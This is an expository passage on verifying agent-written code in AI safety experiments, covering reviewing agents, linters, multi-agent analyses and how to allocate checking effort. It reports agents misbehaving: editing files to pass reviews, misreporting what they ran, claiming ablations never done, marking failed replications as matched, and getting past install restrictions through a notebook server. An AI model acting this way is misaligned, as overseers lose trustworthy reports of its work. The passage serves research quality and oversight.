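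Bai and colleagues also report that the agent's verdict matched the expert's on 89.3% of coherence items, 80.6% of reproducibility items and 81.1% of generalizability items. These rates alone are weak evidence that the agent can find faults, because most verdicts are passes. The charts imply that the experts recorded about 42 failures among roughly 300 reproducibility verdicts, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time.

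Agreement on reproducibility was much lower when the agent couldn't run the code. It was 57.2% when the agent could read all the code and 26.4% when it could read only the final report. Both restricted versions marked too many studies as failing, so a reviewer that can't run the code may mostly produce false alarms.

The experts found 20 faults that MechEvalAgent missed. One report presented a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but the value came from a single translation task. An expert also criticized a study for switching models without a reason, but MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the switch happened only after the first model failed to load. Bai and colleagues count this in the agent's favor. Under Matsen's rule for scientific code, however, the program should have stopped at that point, so the expert was right to object.

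### Faults of the reviewing agents

MechEvalAgent had some of the same faults as the agents it reviewed. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy and rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some functions or changed the copy without reporting it. It also tended to avoid giving negative feedback, and used unclear checklist items as a reason to pass a study.

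Stricter prompts nearly eliminated the edits and the habit of playing down negative evidence. Bai and colleagues also restricted the agent's file access and used version control to detect changes. Such restrictions have to cover every route an agent could use. Goodfire saw agents run a package installation through the notebook server when they could not do it through the normal command line. It is safer to give the reviewer a copy of the project and delete the copy afterward.

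The same reviewer can also reach different verdicts on the same study. Bai and colleagues ran every review three times and passed an item only if all three runs passed it. This rule flags more possible faults, including more false ones. With a majority vote instead, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. Items on which the runs disagree are good ones for a person to check first.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Tan (2025) gave examples of what the reviewer has to catch. Some agents claimed to have run ablations (experiments that switch off part of a model to see what changes) when their code contained none. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component's name appeared in a list. Tan also said his team didn't know how to evaluate the evaluator.

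The team can partly check the reviewer by planting faults, as in mutation testing. They can put the inner join and the faulty parser into a copy of the pipeline and see whether the reviewer reports them. A reviewer that misses both gives little reassurance about the real code, though one that finds both may still miss subtler faults.

### Fifty warnings, nineteen false

Wrong warnings from a reviewing agent also waste time. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, measured this for a tool that looks for 66 known mistakes in scientific Python code, such as a script that accepts a random seed but never uses it. Claude models wrote yes-or-no questions in advance, and a small model on the researcher's own computer answers them for a given file. Unlike MechEvalAgent, the tool doesn't run the code.

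On short test files prepared for each mistake, the tool's answers were 97.7% accurate. On code from 38 published papers, it gave 137 warnings, of which 85 were valid, 45 were invalid and 7 were uncertain. Samsonau counted the uncertain ones as wrong, which gives a precision of 62%. By that count, a reader with 50 warnings should expect about 19 false alarms, which would take more than three hours to check at ten minutes each.

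The two percentages measure different things. About half the prepared files contained the mistake being checked for, but any given mistake is rare in real code. This means a tool can correctly answer "no" more than 99% of the time and many of its warnings can still be false. If the tool answered all 66 questions for all 119 files from the papers, only 52 of its 7,854 answers were false or uncertain warnings.

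Even 62% is probably too high for new code, since Samsonau had used those papers to improve the questions. Over three rounds, precision on them rose from 20% to 62%. Other samples gave these results:

| Code | Precision | False or uncertain among 50 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Papers used to improve the tool | 62% | 19 |
| Papers the tool had not seen | 54% | 23 |
| Notebooks labeled by people, one type of data leakage | 65% | 17 or 18 |
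| Only the "critical" warnings, papers used to improve the tool | 24% | 38 |

The most serious warnings were the least reliable. For the papers, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each warning after seeing it and the surrounding code. Samsonau notes that such a judge may consistently accept or reject certain kinds of warning. Only the notebook result uses human labels, and it covers one type of mistake.

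For the papers, Samsonau measured only how many warnings were right, not how many mistakes the tool missed. In a separate test, the tool found 85% of 148 bugs planted in 50 generated scripts, and 58% of its warnings were correct. The tool reads one file at a time and could not have flagged the inner join in the example, which is a mistake only because of the team's own rule about empty answers.

### Several agents, one question

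Goodfire also lets several agents work on the same open-ended question and treats agreement between them as useful evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how the agents reached agreement.

Before their study of published papers, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of stock-market data and six questions. One question was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Agents that made the same choices got similar results. The growth and the decline can both be calculated correctly, so the spread showed how much the conclusion depended on a choice the question left open.

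The agents' methods varied less than people's. All 150 fitted the same kind of trend line, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The instructions may have encouraged this. Methods also differed by model. For example, on one question, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one measure and all the Opus agents used another.

Letting the agents read each other's work didn't settle their disagreements. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Many results converged after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they copied those reports. Of the agents measuring volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied other agents' files, so repeated analyses are independent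 only if each agent works in a separate environment.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether a reviewing agent can remove differences between the conclusions of AI analysts. Their reviewer read the full transcripts of 4,946 analyses and accepted 67% of them. The accepted analyses still had different conclusions, in some cases about the direction of the effect.

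Prompts that pushed the agent to search for support produced more analyses supporting the hypothesis than prompts that called it implausible. The difference was 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The reviewer rejected 57% of the analyses from prompts that pushed for support, compared with 23% from a neutral prompt, but this reduced the difference without eliminating it. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

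In the example pipeline, a team could give ten agents the saved verdicts and ask for the difference between the models with a 95% interval. Suppose eight report an interval of −0.6 to 12.6 points and two report 0.9 to 11.1. A majority vote would pick the wrong formula. The disagreement is more useful than the vote because it leads the researcher to check which formula fits the experiment's design. The prompt should not mention that the team expects model A to be worse.

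### When the agent sets its own standard

A review can also include formal checks that an agent must pass before it may call a task complete. Hans and Bilionis (2026) built a system with such checks, Paper-replication, in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. The agent gets a paper without its code and lists the claims to reproduce, called targets. For each target, it writes a rule for accepting the result before judging it. Scripts then check that every accepted target has a recorded run, a link to the paper's method, a comparison with the published claim and a place in the final report.

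Codex, running GPT-5.4, replicated four papers three times each. All twelve runs passed every check, and the agent marked all 158 targets as matched. But the runs divided the papers into targets differently and used different kinds of rules for judging a match. For example, a rule could require a number within a set limit or only the same general pattern.

| Subject of the paper | Targets in the three runs | Claims with the same kind of rule in all runs |
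|---|---|---|
| Physical fields with uncertainty | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 |
| Solving equations with neural networks | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Finding unknown coefficients with neural networks | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 |
| Discovering equations from data | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 |

Hans and Bilionis then compared 39 numerical results with fixed limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Two fell outside the limits, although the agent had marked both as matched. One had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%. Results within the limits also varied widely between runs. For one coefficient, the error was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third. Some variation is unavoidable because the papers often omit details such as random seeds.

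The scripts could confirm that a rule existed and that the agent had recorded a comparison, but the agent chose the rule itself. Suppose a team asks an agent to reproduce an earlier paper in which model A gave 20% misaligned answers and model B gave 10%. In one run, the agent might require each rate to be within 8 points of the paper's, and in another, only that A's rate be higher than B's. If the pipeline returned 5% for A and 3% for B, the agent would report a failure in the first run and a match in the second. The researcher should write this rule, as they should any other tolerance.

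### Why a clean review is weak evidence

A reviewing agent may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, just as separately written programs often share errors. Bertran and colleagues raise the possibility that models share blind spots from their training data. Running the same reviewer several times can catch faults it sometimes overlooks, but not those it never recognizes. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that analyses differ even between runs with identical settings, and recommends using models from at least two providers. This may reduce shared errors but doesn't remove them.

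The reviewer also reads the author's own account of what the code is supposed to do, in comments, function names and commit messages. When scicode-lint checks for one type of data leakage, it instructs the model not to report code if a comment describes the choice as intentional. This avoids false alarms, but it also lets an agent turn off the warning by adding a comment. In the example, the faulty parser might include the comment `# unreadable replies count as not misaligned, by design`, even though nobody on the team made that decision. A polished write-up can also persuade a reviewing agent that the work is sound.

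It helps to have the reviewer write down its own result before it sees the author's report. The reviewer can start from the specification, the code without its comments and the saved raw outputs. A second reviewer can then compare the report with the first reviewer's result, as in MechEvalAgent.

### Candidates for a person to confirm

Agent reviews are most useful as a source of possible faults, each of which a person then confirms or rejects. Goodfire says human verification is the main limit on how many experiments its agents can run, so a warning should be quick to check. The team can require four things for each one:

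1. The file and line.
2. The sentence of the specification that the line violates.
3. An input that shows the fault.
4. The output the reviewer expects for that input, and the output the code gives.

For the inner join, the reviewer would point to the `merge` line in `tables.py`, cite the rule that all 200 prompts stay in the comparison, and report that the joined table has only 170 rows. The researcher can count the rows in a minute without trusting the reviewer's reasoning. If the reviewer can't produce an input that shows the fault, the warning may still be right, but the researcher can check it after the warnings that include such an input.

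Some warnings can't be demonstrated with an input because they concern judgment. If the warning is "The 200 prompts are too similar to each other," a person has to read the prompts to decide. Once the researcher confirms a fault, the input that showed it can become a permanent test that the agent can't edit. If the researcher rejects a warning, a short note with the reason saves the next person from checking it again.

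## How much checking each step warrants

A team that applied every check to every step of the example pipeline might spend weeks checking an experiment that an agent wrote in an afternoon. Some steps need only a quick read, while others justify writing a second version by hand. No published study seems to compare ways of dividing this effort in safety research, so the advice below rests mostly on reasoning and assumed error rates, with some evidence from other sciences.

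### Five questions about a step

Five questions help to set the level of checking:

1. Would an error in this step change the reported result?
2. Would the error show without anyone looking for it?
3. Can the team compare the step's output with something it trusts?
4. How much code changed, and was the change meant to alter any results?
5. What will people decide on the basis of the result?

Questions 1 and 2 correspond to two factors in a formula from Soergel (2015), *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*. The formula estimates how many errors affect one run of a program by multiplying the number of lines, the share of them that run, the errors per line, the chance that an error meaningfully changes the result, and the chance that the wrong result looks plausible to the scientist. For a program of 100,000 lines, Soergel assumes that 20% of the lines run, that there are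 10 errors per 1,000 lines, and that each of the last two factors is 10%, which gives two errors per run. For a carefully tested program of 1,000 lines that all run, he assumes one error, a 10% chance that it matters, and a 50% chance that the wrong result looks plausible, which gives 0.05 errors per run. He sets the last factor higher here because testing has already removed many of the bugs that produce absurd output.

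Soergel calls these inputs "rank speculation." He thinks a team can measure or estimate the first three factors, but that the last two are unknown for most programs. A researcher can still judge them roughly for a single step. For example, a wrong label in step 5 changes the misalignment rate and is hard to spot because it looks like any other label, whereas a wrong color in the plot changes no number.

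Having something to compare the code with can make a check both quick and convincing. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a neuroscientist describes having Claude Code write a version of an existing analysis tool meant to run faster on a Mac's graphics chip. Quick tests against the original showed that the new version was much slower and, despite the agent's claims, didn't use the chip at all.

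Question 4 comes from the OpenAI field report, in which Li and colleagues found that validation took more work when a project affected more software or introduced or changed more scientific behavior. Small changes meant to preserve behavior needed only an exact comparison of outputs. Broader rewrites that did not aim for identical output needed comparisons on several datasets and in the programs that use the output. Projects without an exact reference needed simulated data with known properties or criteria fixed in advance. These findings are the researchers' reading of eight selected projects, and they did not measure the work validation took.

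The size of a change and its effect on results can point in different directions. Moving MHCflurry to another machine-learning library changed nearly 10,000 lines, yet its developers could compare old and new predictions. The new samplers in the bayesm project had no exact counterpart in the original package, and comparing averages missed their defects. In the example pipeline, a change of 12 lines can need more checking than one of 300:

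| Change by the agent | Lines | Meant to alter results? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the parser to its own file | 150 | No | Rerun steps 5 to 8 on the saved replies and require identical output files |
| Rewrites steps 6 and 7 with a faster table library | 300 | No | The same comparison, plus inputs with empty and duplicate answers |
| Adds the label "unreadable" | 12 | Yes | Read every reply whose label changed, and recalculate both rates by hand |
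| Samples five answers per prompt instead of one | 60 | Yes | Write the new metric by hand and plant a new set of answers |

### The eight steps

The next table applies the first three questions to the whole pipeline, for a result that the team plans to share.

| Step | Would an error change the result? | Would it show by itself? | What can the team compare with? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the prompts | Yes | Rarely | Nothing, except for counts and copies | Read all 200, and use assertions to find duplicates and overlap with the training data |
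| 2. Sample the answers | Yes | Sometimes, as empty or cut-off answers | The models and settings the team chose | Compare these with the run record, and read 30 random answers |
| 3. Build the judge prompt | Yes | No | The team's definition of "misaligned" | Read one finished judge prompt word by word |
| 4. Call the judge | Yes | Sometimes, as missing replies | The provider's usage record | Compare the number of calls and the model's name |
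| 5. Parse the verdicts | Yes | No | A person's reading of the same replies | Label a sample by hand, and run the planted answers |
| 6. Filter and join | Yes | No | Expected row counts and a subset matched by hand | Redo ten prompts by hand, and run planted answers that include empty ones |
| 7. Compute the rates and interval | Yes | Rarely | A hand calculation | Test against that calculation, and run a simulated null check |
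| 8. Plot | Not the numbers | Usually | The numbers from step 7 | Glance at the bars and labels next to those numbers |

Steps 5 and 6 get the most checking. An error in either changes the result without a visible sign, and both must handle whatever the models return, including replies in unexpected formats. Both steps also allow strong checks, because a person can determine the right label for a reply or the right rows for a prompt.

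The formula in step 7 matters just as much, as the two intervals for the same data showed. But the function is short and a hand calculation gives the exact answer, so a few tests remove most of the risk. A quick look at the plot is enough if the researcher compares it with the numbers, because a graph with the two models' names swapped looks normal.

An error in the prompts or the judge prompt can ruin the experiment, and tests find few of these errors, so a person has to read them. This takes an hour at most. A second reader who didn't write the specification may notice an ambiguity that the first one missed.

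It is best to check steps 1 to 3 before the full run. Fixing a mistake in the judge prompt afterward means paying for 400 new judge calls, and fixing one in the prompts that produce the answers also means sampling all the answers again.

The team can also lower the risk of a step so it needs less checking. Some providers can force a model's reply into a fixed format, which prevents most malformed verdicts. The parser would still have to handle refusals and replies that hit the length limit.

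### Where a check reduces the risk most

A calculation with assumed rates shows how much the choice of steps to check matters. Suppose steps 5 and 6 each have a 15% chance of containing a silent error and the other six steps each have a 2% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one silent error in the pipeline is 1 − 0.98⁶ × 0.85², or about 36%.

A check that catches 80% of the errors in a step would lower a 15% risk of error to 3% and a 2% risk to 0.4%.

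| Steps that get the check | Chance of at least one silent error |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Two of the safe steps | 34% |
| All six safe steps | 29% |
| Steps 5 and 6 | 17% |
| All eight steps | 8% |

Checking the two risky steps reduces the total risk more than checking all six safe ones. Even a check that catches only half the errors in steps 5 and 6 would reduce the total risk to 24%. After the better check, steps 5 and 6 each have a 3% risk left, close to the 2% of the other steps, so further checking helps about equally at any step. Repeating the same check on a step probably catches less than 80% of the remaining errors, because it tends to miss the same ones again.

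Nobody has measured these rates for safety experiments. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) cites a mass replication that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies from twelve leading economics and political science journals. This suggests the total risk could be in the tens of percent, though not every coding error changes a result and researchers probably wrote most of that code themselves.

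The team may also misjudge which steps are risky. If the 15% risks were really in steps 3 and 7, careful work on steps 5 and 6 would leave the total risk at 34%. A planted-effect check partly protects against this, because the planted answers pass through steps 3 to 8 and can reveal an error in any of them.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how long a check should take. The limit is the chance that the check catches an error, multiplied by the hours that a wrong result would waste. Suppose the team will spend 100 hours on follow-up work that makes sense only if model A is worse. A check that catches 80% of errors is then worth up to 12 hours on a step with a 15% risk of error, and up to 1.6 hours on a step with a 2% risk. If the result only determines what the team tries that afternoon, and a mistake would waste five hours, these limits fall to 36 minutes and about 5 minutes. This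 kind of limit doesn't make sense when a company will use the result to decide whether to release a model, because a wrong decision would mostly harm people outside the team.

### Checks that go out of date

Because the cost of a wrong result rises as more people rely on it, the level of checking should rise over the course of a project:

| Stage | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| First look at an idea | Assertions, ten random answers with their labels, and the planted answers if the team already has some |
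| Before starting work that depends on the result | Steps 3, 5 and 6 in full |
| Before sharing a claim outside the team | Everything in the table of eight steps |
| After an edit to any step | That step and every later step that uses its output |

The last row is easy to forget. A check covers only the version of the code and data that it examined. Barnes describes a project in which Step 2 creates a file that Step 8 uses. An agent later modifies the Step 2 script without telling the researcher, so the result of Step 8 is out of date even though nobody has touched Step 8.

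Suppose the team finishes checking the example pipeline on Monday. On Wednesday, the agent changes the judge prompt in step 3 so that the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. The explanations are long, so some replies now hit the length limit before the verdict. The parser in step 5 hasn't changed, so its diff is empty and its tests still pass. But Monday's hand labels are for replies in the old format, so they are no longer evidence that the parser works.

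Barnes built a program, vaibify, that detects this. It tracks which files each step reads and writes, and records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file does. By default, it checks for changes every five seconds. When somebody edits a step the researcher has already verified, vaibify alerts the researcher and marks the dependency as failed in every later step that relies on it. It finds dependencies by searching the code for commands that read files. This misses indirect dependencies, which researchers can add by hand.

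A team without such a program can store the hashes with each completed check, along with the date and the checker's name. A short script can then list every check whose code or input has changed since. Automated checks, such as assertions and tests, are easy to repeat after each edit. Checks that depend on a person's reading are slow to repeat, so it is best to edit steps 1 to 3 as little as possible once the hand labeling has started. An edit to step 7 requires much less rechecking, since it affects only steps 7 and 8.

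Barnes's program also has a sandbox mode for free exploration, where work does not count toward any level of his trust scale. If the work looks promising, the researcher presses a button to turn it into a project, and the requirements begin to apply. One requirement is that the researcher approve every step, but the program sets no rules for when or why to approve, so a hurried researcher could approve all eight steps without opening a file.

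### A scale for provenance

Barnes proposes a six-level scale, the PROOF Ladder, for projects in which agents write the code. The name stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-consistent | The code and data agree with each other, are under version control and pass a clear set of tests |
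| 2 | Published | The data are public, with a statement of how the researchers used AI |
| 3 | Reproducible | Others can regenerate the results from instructions, ideally byte for byte, and the original team confirms having done so |
| 4 | Traceable | The public record covers the raw data, every change to the files, the prompts to the agent and what people did by hand |
| 5 | Regenerated | The researcher builds a new pipeline with a different agent and gets results within ranges published in advance |
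| 6 | Attested | Independent researchers publicly confirm that they regenerated the results with several agents |

The scale grades a result's provenance, meaning how well others can trace where it came from and what the AI did to it, rather than its correctness. Barnes writes that even a Level 6 result may rest on corrupt observations, conceptual misunderstandings or identical bugs from different agents. He also calls the levels somewhat arbitrary, and his own program supports only the first three.

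The faulty parser from the example could reach a high level on this scale. The pipeline could reach Level 1 with a test that expects unreadable replies to count as "not misaligned." At Level 3, other researchers would run the published code on the saved replies and get the same wrong rates, 11% and 9%. Level 4 would add a complete history of the mistake, which would help someone looking for it.

At Level 5, a different agent would probably write a different parser. Suppose the new parser works, and the new pipeline reports 16% for model A where the old one reported 11%. The team might not notice a problem, because two correct runs on 200 prompts can easily differ by about six points at these rates, and a published range that allows for this would accept 16% as a match. The team would learn more by running the new parser on the old saved replies, where the labels should agree exactly.

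*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* illustrates the same limit with software that scores the quality of medical images. The study put six realistic defects into the software. The usual reproducibility measures (a fixed seed, a pinned software environment, a stored expected output and released code) detected none of them, and the errors in the reported score reached 90%. A stored output that already contains the defect will match every later run. The paper doesn't survey published studies or claim that such errors are common.

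A team that reports a PROOF level should therefore also say which checks of correctness it made.

### Less scrutiny for welcome results

One argument for more checking in safety work is the bias described earlier, that researchers look for bugs mainly when results surprise them. In *Error detection bias in research*, a researcher describes this habit from experience. Why Evolution Is True's *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (2015) quotes an account of a 2004 study that followed 165 experiments in three molecular biology laboratories. In 88% of the cases where results didn't match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment. They may often have been right, since broken experiments commonly produce strange results, but an equally broken experiment that produces the expected result may go unchecked.

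Ferman and Finamor tested this in a randomized experiment with 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. Applicants analyzed data from an invented trial of a teaching program in two states. They had first seen six real studies in which similar programs had positive effects, and most expected another positive effect. The documentation stated that a test score of 99 meant the score was missing. Leaving the 99s in the analysis would produce a clearly positive effect in one state and a clearly negative one in the other, though the true effect in both was about zero. The order of the two states was random.

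Among applicants who could run the required type of analysis, 7.8% noticed the error when it produced the expected positive result in the first state. An unexpected result raised this by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, or 18%. The evidence for the increase is weak. The estimate comes from a method that Ferman and Finamor added after the experiment, with a two-sided p-value of 0.051. Their preregistered comparison gave 1.0 points and was far from significant. Stronger programmers noticed the error more often, but the estimated effect of an unexpected result was no smaller among them.

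The bias in this experiment was small. Suppose two errors are equally likely in the example pipeline, one that supports the team's hypothesis and one that contradicts it. At the experiment's rates, the team would miss the supporting error 92.2% of the time and the contradicting one 90.8% of the time, so 50.4% of the remaining errors would support the hypothesis. If a team instead caught 80% of the errors that gave unwelcome results and only 10% of those that gave welcome ones, 82% of the remaining errors would support the hypothesis. The bias therefore grows as people get better at finding errors after a surprise, unless they also search when they are not surprised.

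Ferman and Finamor studied job applicants working on an invented dataset, who differ from a safety team with months invested in a hypothesis. They tested expected results and only conjecture that the same holds for results that researchers hope for. More than nine in ten applicants overlooked the error in the first state, whether or not the result surprised them. That miss rate is a stronger reason for routine checks than the difference between applicants who saw expected results and those who saw surprising ones.

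The experiment also bears on null checks. Ferman and Finamor point out that in a placebo test, researchers both expect and want to find nothing. If a bug hides an effect, the test appears to have worked and nobody looks further. This is another reason to run a null check together with a planted effect.

Researchers who want to show that a training dataset is dangerous will welcome a high misalignment rate, while a company that hopes to release a model will welcome a low one. The simplest way to keep these preferences from influencing the checks is to decide on the checks in advance and complete them before anyone sees which model has the higher rate. Until then, the script can replace the names A and B with random codes.

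### Errors that nothing corrects later

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), gives a different reason for caution. It considers plans to have AI agents do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. That research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden goal.

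In most fields, they argue, later work or the behavior of real systems exposes mistakes that an experiment missed. In alignment, a developer who trusts an overly optimistic assessment could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Agents' mistakes may also be hard to spot, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Some may be mistakes that no person would make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the tested model that it is being evaluated.

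Other fields correct errors more slowly than this contrast may suggest. Soergel notes that errors in BLOSUM62, a table biologists use constantly to compare proteins, went unnoticed for 15 years. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that correction works well in physics and less well in psychology. Their argument is stronger on the harm an error can do before it is corrected. A faulty protein comparison wastes research effort, whereas a faulty safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

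They also say little about the code itself. They count writing code for an experiment among the "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and reserve most of their concern for "fuzzy" tasks such as judging whether an experiment measures the right thing. A team could check its pipeline perfectly and still be asking the judge a question that has little to do with how the model behaves after release. They do add, however, that seemingly crisp tasks contain many judgment calls about details. How to treat empty answers in step 6 is one of these, and a team can discover such calls only by checking the code.

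The argument therefore supports heavy checking for results that feed into a decision to release a model, but gives much less reason to check every early experiment as heavily. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which studied agents working on ten known failures, falls between these two cases. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure success on those tasks, so other researchers can retest the claimed improvements. The paper warns that its findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that its measurements are only proxies for misalignment after release.

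Bowkis and colleagues point out that ten papers suggesting a model is safe are weaker evidence than they appear if they share a false assumption, because they can all be wrong together. The same is true of experiments that share code. Suppose ten experiments use ten separately written parsers, each with a 15% chance of a silent error. One or two of the experiments will probably be wrong, and it is practically impossible that all ten are. If they all use the same parser, there is a 15% chance that all ten are wrong. One careful check of that parser protects every experiment, so code that several experiments use deserves the highest level of checking even when each experiment is minor.

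### The cost of slow checking

Checking one experiment heavily also leaves less time for others. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressure to work quickly and will miss more errors. Requiring every check on every experiment would add to that pressure, and people would probably respond by checking everything superficially.

Goodfire gives a reason to leave some work unchecked. It uses the term "validation debt" for agents' output that nobody has reviewed yet, and says this debt can be deep or shallow. Unreviewed software creates deep debt, because people can no longer understand the program well enough to change it and depend on agents for every later change. Unreviewed experiments create shallow debt, because researchers can keep working on related questions without them.

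This description fits an experiment that nobody uses again, and it justifies the light checks in the first stage. It is less convincing once something depends on the experiment. Goodfire itself says that researchers often start several parallel experiments immediately after a successful first one. If a bug produced that success, the follow-up experiments have no valid basis. One kind of debt can also become the other. If an agent copies the parser from an early experiment into the next nine, the parser is now shared software, even if the team doesn't call it that.

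If a team postpones full checks until it wants to share a claim, it never fully checks the experiments it abandons, and it may abandon one because of a bug. In the example, the faulty parser shrank a six-point difference to two points. A team that saw no clear difference would probably drop the question and move on to another dataset without running the full check, and might remember the fine-tuning data as harmless.

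The light level of checking should therefore include a test that can detect a lost effect. Once a team has 400 answers with hand-checked labels, running them through a new version of the pipeline takes 400 judge calls and a few minutes of attention. This test would have shown that the parser was losing misaligned answers before anyone concluded that the two models were alike.
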